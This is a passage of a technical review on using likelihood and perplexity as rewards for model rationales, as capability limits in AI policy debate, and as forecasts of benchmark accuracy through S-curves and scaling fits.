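| Probability | 3.62 | 470 tokens |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 tokens |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 tokens |
| Fine-tuning, no rationale | 3.04 | 5 tokens |

The model learned nothing from the probability reward, because no model has a realistic chance of reproducing a long proof word for word. At Llama's original loss, the probability of a 200-token proof is about 10^−112, so every rationale receives a reward of practically zero. The log-probability reward did improve likelihood, but the rationales shrank to nine tokens, including formatting, so the model was doing little more than predicting the proof directly. Its perplexity matched that of ordinary fine-tuning.

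The same thing happened with Qwen, and with both models on general instructions. On the proofs, likelihood improved as the written reasoning disappeared, so the improvement can't be evidence of better rationales. The experiment doesn't show whether the models became better at proving theorems, because nobody graded any proofs they wrote.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely cause in the models before training. They sampled 1,000 rationales for each of 100 problems. For a given problem, longer rationales tended to give the right answer a lower log-probability. Reinforcement learning compares rationales for the same problem, so it initially favours the short ones. On the short-answer mathematics problems, rationales also shrank at first but then grew back.

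Attempts to keep the rationales had little success. Penalizing short rationales, or penalizing the model for moving too far from its original version, preserved their length but made likelihood worse. First training the model to predict proofs with rationales present kept the rationales at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of ordinary fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did beat fine-tuning on long answers with JEPO, but only after training for about ten times as long. Rationales may therefore help eventually but take too long to learn. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model writing a long answer can do some of its reasoning internally as it writes, so it gains less from a separate rationale.

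RLP's rationales helped more, although its reward is also a log-probability. One possible explanation is that RLP trains only the rationale, while the method of Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trains the model to predict the answer. If the model can improve its reward by learning the answers directly, it depends less on the rationale. Another is that a rationale in RLP has to help predict only one token, which is easier than helping with a whole proof. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

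### Selecting notes by perplexity

A model that sees a text in advance can raise the text's likelihood more easily, by revealing parts of it. The annotation model in REER-PT, which inserts explanatory notes into documents, sees the text in advance. It rewrites each note, typically 500 to 1,000 words long, one part at a time and keeps whichever version gives the following text the lowest perplexity. Unlike BoLT's importance weights, perplexity does not penalize notes that a model would be unlikely to write unprompted.

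Que and colleagues filter out notes that reveal the text, but they describe this check as coming before the rewriting, so rewriting could reintroduce hints. They found that only about 0.05% of 13-word sequences in the finished notes also appear in the source document. This rules out extensive word-for-word copying, but a paraphrase could reveal just as much.

The notes made the selected text easier to predict. Its perplexity fell from 24.8 without notes to 21.9 with the first drafts and 20.5 after rewriting, so two-thirds of the improvement came before any rewriting to lower perplexity. Que and colleagues didn't train a model on the first drafts, so their benchmark results can't show whether optimizing the notes for likelihood made them better training data. The BoLT test with different values of K is better evidence because it changed only the strength of the selection.

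The model trained on the finished notes scored higher than the model trained on the original text on all 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MATH (35.7% compared with 34.2%). But it scored 1.8 to 2.7 points lower on all three programming tests. Que and colleagues examined individual cases and concluded that notes in the middle of a program can disrupt its structure and encourage the model to mix explanations with code. Every note had passed the perplexity test, so a note can make the next lines of a program easier to predict and still make the model worse at programming.

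These scores come from one training run for each corpus, and the augmented corpus was about 4% larger. Que and colleagues also show that the model trained with notes generally had a lower training loss late in the run. The two losses aren't comparable, because that model's loss includes the notes, which are easier to predict than ordinary text. Loss on the same held-out documents for both models would have been more useful, but they don't report it.

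### Perplexity as a yardstick for the strongest models

Likelihood can also lose its meaning when people use it to set a limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and agree on shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to predict text, and that other methods mostly make use of that intelligence. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

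To support the proposal, OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse these figures for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. This supports the level claim across generations of models, though the later generations also had better training after pretraining.

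Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica reports that Anthropic also raised two problems with a limit. It would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment challenges, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

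According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is measured on the base model, before that stage, so it stays the same however much the later training adds. Measuring the finished model's loss wouldn't solve this problem, because in experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, right-or-wrong rewards could raise accuracy while making perplexity worse.

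In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the size of this effect for reasoning models with downloadable weights. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models whose base versions have the same perplexity, scores still rise about 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall. The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 75%, and the result is similar whether perplexity is measured on code or web text. If it carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a cap left companies able to improve only the later stages of training.

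Pachocki had already named progress outside pretraining as a weakness of the proposal, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a clear connection to practical safety tests, and uncertainty about how low perplexity can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but prefer other ways of slowing development, partly because companies could get around a perplexity limit. They point out that one could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". It would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text could be very high even if it reasoned extremely well.

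## Whether a steeper curve forecasts larger accuracy gains

A researcher who picks a self-training method after a few rounds has to predict how it will perform in later ones. Ruan and colleagues found that likelihood improved more steeply over four rounds when the rationale generator kept improving than when they froze it. If a steeper likelihood curve forecasts larger accuracy gains, the improving generator should also raise accuracy faster as training continues. Whether it does depends on how many percentage points of accuracy each reduction in loss brings, which changes as a model improves.

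### Equal loss gains, unequal accuracy gains

Accuracy can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so it often follows an S-curve as loss falls. Suppose a model's accuracy depends on its loss L as follows:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(10(L − 1)))

Reducing the loss by 0.1 raises accuracy by about 1 percentage point when the loss starts at 1.5, and by about 24 points when it starts at 1.05, near the steepest part of the curve. When the loss starts at 0.6, accuracy rises by only about 1 point, because the model already solves 98% of the problems.

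Suppose two methods start at a loss of 1.2. In each round, method A lowers the loss by 0.15 and method B by 0.10.

| Round | Loss, A | Loss, B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.20 | 1.20 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 37.8% | 26.9% | 10.9 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 92.4% | 73.1% | 19.3 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 |

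A's loss curve is steeper throughout, but in the fourth round A gains 6 points of accuracy and B gains 15, because A has few problems left to solve. A's lead in accuracy shrinks after the second round, even though its lead in loss grows in every round.

The opposite can happen lower on the curve. If one model's loss stays 0.05 below another's, its accuracy lead grows from 0.4 points at losses of 1.45 and 1.50 to 11 points at losses of 1.05 and 1.10. A widening accuracy gap therefore doesn't prove that the loss curves are diverging. The BoLT models were probably on this lower part of the curve for MATH, since even GPT-4o-mini's rationales had brought the same base model to only 25% accuracy.

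### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

One way to handle the S-curve is to forecast loss first and then convert it into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to predict two large models' accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. One model had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 5 trillion. The forecasts relied on a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two large models.

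The first step predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The second step converts this loss into accuracy with an S-curve. Bhagia and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each benchmark to about 1,400 measurements taken during the small models' training. The curves differ greatly in steepness. At their steepest points, they imply that reducing loss by 0.1 bits per byte adds about 22 points of accuracy on HellaSwag but only about 5 on CommonsenseQA.

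The forecasts for both large models came within 2 points of the measured accuracy on four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, but missed by 10 to 11 points on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first step overestimated the loss on these questions by 7.0%. The second step would have missed the accuracy by 7.6% even with the correct loss, and the complete forecast missed it by 16.9%.

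Small errors in loss matter most where the S-curve is steep. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that accounts for wrong answer options. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to random guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. For the larger model, a 0.6% error in this loss led to a 2.9% error in accuracy.

Forecasts also need models that aren't too much smaller than the target. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the compute for their ladder of small models from 3.2% to 0.1% of what the 7-billion-parameter target needed, the forecast error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

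### Forecasting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the intermediate loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks, including GSM8K. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed, they predict accuracy Q from training compute C:

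−log Q = A / C^α

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. The formula also produces an S-curve. For example, if ten times as much compute halves −log Q, each tenfold increase replaces accuracy with its square root. Accuracy then goes from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The gain per step rises from 9 points to about 25 and then falls to 19, even though the exponent α stays the same. When two methods follow this formula, comparing their exponents is therefore fairer than comparing their point gains per round.

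Krajewski and colleagues fitted several formulas to their smaller models, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

| Forecast | Average error on larger models | R² on smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, formula above | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Direct, more flexible curve | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 points | 0.943 |
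| Two steps, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 points | 0.974 |

They attribute the larger errors of the two-step forecasts to the second step amplifying mistakes from the first. But the two-step formulas also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so the choice of formulas may be part of the cause. Even the direct forecast was less reliable for mathematics. Its largest error on any benchmark was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

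Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion when they tried to combine their two steps into one. Their combined formula had seven constants, which they fitted to only the 16 finished models. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve didn't change with model size. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only two constants per benchmark and had 48 training budgets. They also predicted much less far ahead than Bhagia and colleagues, whose large models took roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model.

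Direct forecasting therefore seems better when there are plenty of accuracy results and the target isn't far away. It can't help much when small models are still guessing. Loss may then be the only measure that changes enough to fit. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance.

Krajewski and colleagues also warn that their results depend on the training text. When they trained only on C4, a collection of web text, the models' scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. They add that continued pretraining may require a different formula. BoLT is a form of continued pretraining, and its training text changes with every new set of rationales.

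### How often accuracy follows a regular trend

Both kinds of forecast assume that accuracy improves in a regular way. Gadre and colleagues based their main forecasts on 17 of the 46 tasks in their study. Lourie and colleagues checked the assumption on all 46, found a predictable trend on only 18 (39%), and sorted the rest into five kinds of irregular trend.

| Trend | What happens to performance as loss falls |
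|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a curve that a simple formula turns into a straight line |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relationship to loss |
| Breakthrough | It barely changes, then rises sharply |

Given the 39% figure, a researcher can't assume that a new benchmark will follow a smooth trend. Loss may still be informative on some of the other tasks, because a breakthrough may be the lower half of an S-curve, which results from larger models could help to fit. The figure also comes from only one set of tasks and models.

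Changing the held-out text can also change which training corpus looks better. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 follow the same curve as models trained on RedPajama when Lourie and colleagues measure loss on C4. When they measure loss on computer code, the C4 models score much higher at the same loss. On the conversational test described earlier, switching from C4 to code reverses the order of the two corpora.

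The same task can show different trends in different studies. CommonsenseQA performance changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved regularly in those of Magnusson and colleagues, who used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend over the wider range of losses in Gadre and colleagues' study but none in Magnusson and colleagues' study, because the models' losses were too similar. Four bootstrap rounds could easily cover too narrow a range of losses to show a trend.

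### A steeper slope or a one-off gain

A method can beat a baseline by a constant offset or by a steeper slope. Suppose the baseline's loss falls by 0.05 nats each time the amount of text doubles. A method that is always 0.05 nats ahead needs half as much text to reach a given loss, however long training continues. A method that starts at the same loss as the baseline but improves by 0.06 nats per doubling is 0.01 nats ahead after one doubling and 0.10 ahead after ten, and its lead keeps growing.

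A one-time gain and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart in the BoLT experiment with new pages in every round, because all the runs share the same first round. If a better generator gave a single gain of 0.02 nats in round two, its lead over the four rounds would be 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. A true change of slope might give 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. A straight line fitted to either set of leads slopes upwards, so distinguishing them requires checking whether the lead is still growing in the last rounds.

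In the published plots, the lead on MATH kept growing, which is evidence against a single early gain. But the S-curve relating loss to accuracy could have turned a constant lead in loss into a growing lead in accuracy. The likelihood curves are better evidence that the slope changed, because they don't depend on this conversion.

A steeper slope could also come from a series of one-off gains. If each new generator writes somewhat better rationales than the last, the lead grows with every round. Once the generator stops improving, the two curves should run parallel. On the fixed corpus, few-shot MATH accuracy had levelled off by round four, so the extra steepness might not last many more rounds.

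### What four rounds and three runs can establish

Suppose a single accuracy measurement has a standard deviation of 1 point from chance alone. The slope of a line fitted to four rounds of one training run then has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points per doubling of text. With three runs of each method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their slopes extends about 1 point per doubling in either direction. So one method could finish three points ahead after three doublings without clear evidence that its slope is steeper. Ten runs of each would narrow the interval to about 0.4 points per doubling in either direction.

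This calculation assumes that errors in different rounds are independent. In the second BoLT set-up, each round continues training the same model, so a bad round can also lower later scores. Treating the 12 measurements from three runs as 12 separate experiments would therefore make the slope look more certain than it is.

Likelihood varies less from run to run than accuracy, so three runs can establish its slope more precisely. But it is hard to forecast accuracy from a small difference in loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares 150-million-parameter models trained on altered versions of the same text. Differences of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 points of average accuracy, and the model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy. Noise in benchmark scores could easily hide the effect of a real difference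 in loss of that size.

Ruan and colleagues report the best result from each run, which may exaggerate the gains in later rounds. Round four used four times as much new text as round one, so if they tested the models at regular intervals, it gave them about four times as many chances to record a lucky score. With 1 point of independent noise, the best of four scores is about 1.0 points too high on average, and the best of 16 is about 1.8 points too high. This would make every accuracy curve a little too steep. The bias should affect the runs with improving and frozen generators about equally, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

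Four points also can't show whether a curve will stay straight. Suppose the losses over four rounds are 1.300, 1.240, 1.192 and 1.154, with the text doubling each round. A straight line comes within 0.006 of every point, but the losses also fit a curve on which each gain is 20% smaller than the last and loss never falls below 1.0. By round eight, the line predicts a loss of 0.95 and the flattening curve predicts 1.06. The S-curve from the start of this section converts those losses to accuracies of about 61% and 35%.

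Larger studies also leave a lot of uncertainty. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* used more than 250,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to study how loss changes with model size and data. To measure uncertainty, it drew random samples from its training runs 200 times and refitted its formula for loss each time. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent on model size was 0.22 to 0.37, which means that making a model ten times larger could remove anywhere from about 40% to about 57% of the loss that depends on size.

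### When rationales move the curve

Using a loss-to-accuracy curve fitted to many ordinary models might avoid some of this noise, but the forecast works only if models trained on rationales follow the same curve.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that a steeper curve forecasts larger accuracy gains. They compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions across more than 6,000 saved models. The curve relating the two losses moved substantially when the training text changed, but hardly at all with model size or optimizer settings, and only slightly with a very different architecture. Even removing duplicates from The Pile, a large text collection, shifted the curve slightly.

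BoLT adds more than two rationale tokens for every token of original text, a much larger change than removing duplicates. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't test rationales, and they measured likelihood on the answers instead of accuracy. But their results make it risky to assume that the curve stays the same.

Suppose training on rationales makes a model more accurate at the same loss, so that the S-curve moves 0.1 nats to the right. A model with a loss of 1.05 would then solve 62% of the problems, rather than the 38% that the curve for ordinary models predicts. If each round's rationales moved the curve again, accuracy would change partly because loss fell and partly because the curve moved. The slope of the loss curve measures only the fall in loss.

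Few-shot GSM8K accuracy fell over the BoLT rounds even as loss on mathematical pages improved. If that decline was not noise, the results cannot fit a single curve on which accuracy rises as loss falls.

Some evidence does support a shared curve. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, a single curve held for models trained on repeated text and on another model's paraphrases. The study leaves training on a model's own text to future work. Paraphrases may also change a model less than BoLT does, because they don't teach it to reason in a separate format before it answers.

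The relationship is inexact even when the text stays the same. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small during pretraining. After fine-tuning, the models had to solve reasoning tasks by writing out their steps. Lower pretraining loss generally went with better results, but in three of five groups of models, some models with lower loss did worse than others with higher loss.

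### Curves fitted across rounds of self-training

Ruan and colleagues plot likelihood and accuracy separately and don't fit a curve from one to the other across bootstrap rounds. Some other studies of self-training fit accuracy directly to the amount of training, without using loss. *MARGE* (2025), which trains models on their own attempts at mathematics problems, fits this formula to scores on 500 MATH problems:

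accuracy = c₁ + c₂ ln(number of self-training samples)

| Method | c₁ | c₂ | Points gained per doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARGE | 53.05 | 2.287 | 1.6 |
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 52.92 | 1.302 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own selected solutions | 54.89 | 0.990 | 0.7 |

Fine-tuning has the highest constant but the lowest slope, so MARGE's fitted line soon rises above fine-tuning's. A result like this would justify choosing a method by its slope, but the formula describes only the period before performance levels off. The study also left out other methods that levelled off too soon to give enough points for a fit. Nor can the formula hold indefinitely, since it would eventually predict accuracy above 100%.

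*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) avoids that problem with an S-curve that has an upper limit. The curve predicts the share of training problems solved at least once, using the number of answers generated so far as a measure of compute. When the study removed up to 30% of the data from the end of training, or a random half of the points, the estimated upper limit varied by only 1.1%. This is a useful test for any forecast. However, the cumulative share of solved problems can never fall, so it is easier to fit than accuracy on new problems.

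A slope on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains a software agent over several rounds, while the model that creates its practice problems also improves. With 101, 400 and 1,000 source tasks, the agent's best scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, were 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3%. On TerminalBench, which tests other command-line work, the scores were 17.5%, 17.7% and 16.1%. These differences are small, and they provide no evidence that faster progress on the practiced skill brings faster progress elsewhere.

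Early gains can also reverse. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on text it had generated. Its few-shot GSM8K accuracy rose at first, but the gains disappeared as training continued. A forecast based on the first few GSM8K measurements would have predicted further improvement just before accuracy began to fall. Some of the self-generated text did produce lasting gains on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag.
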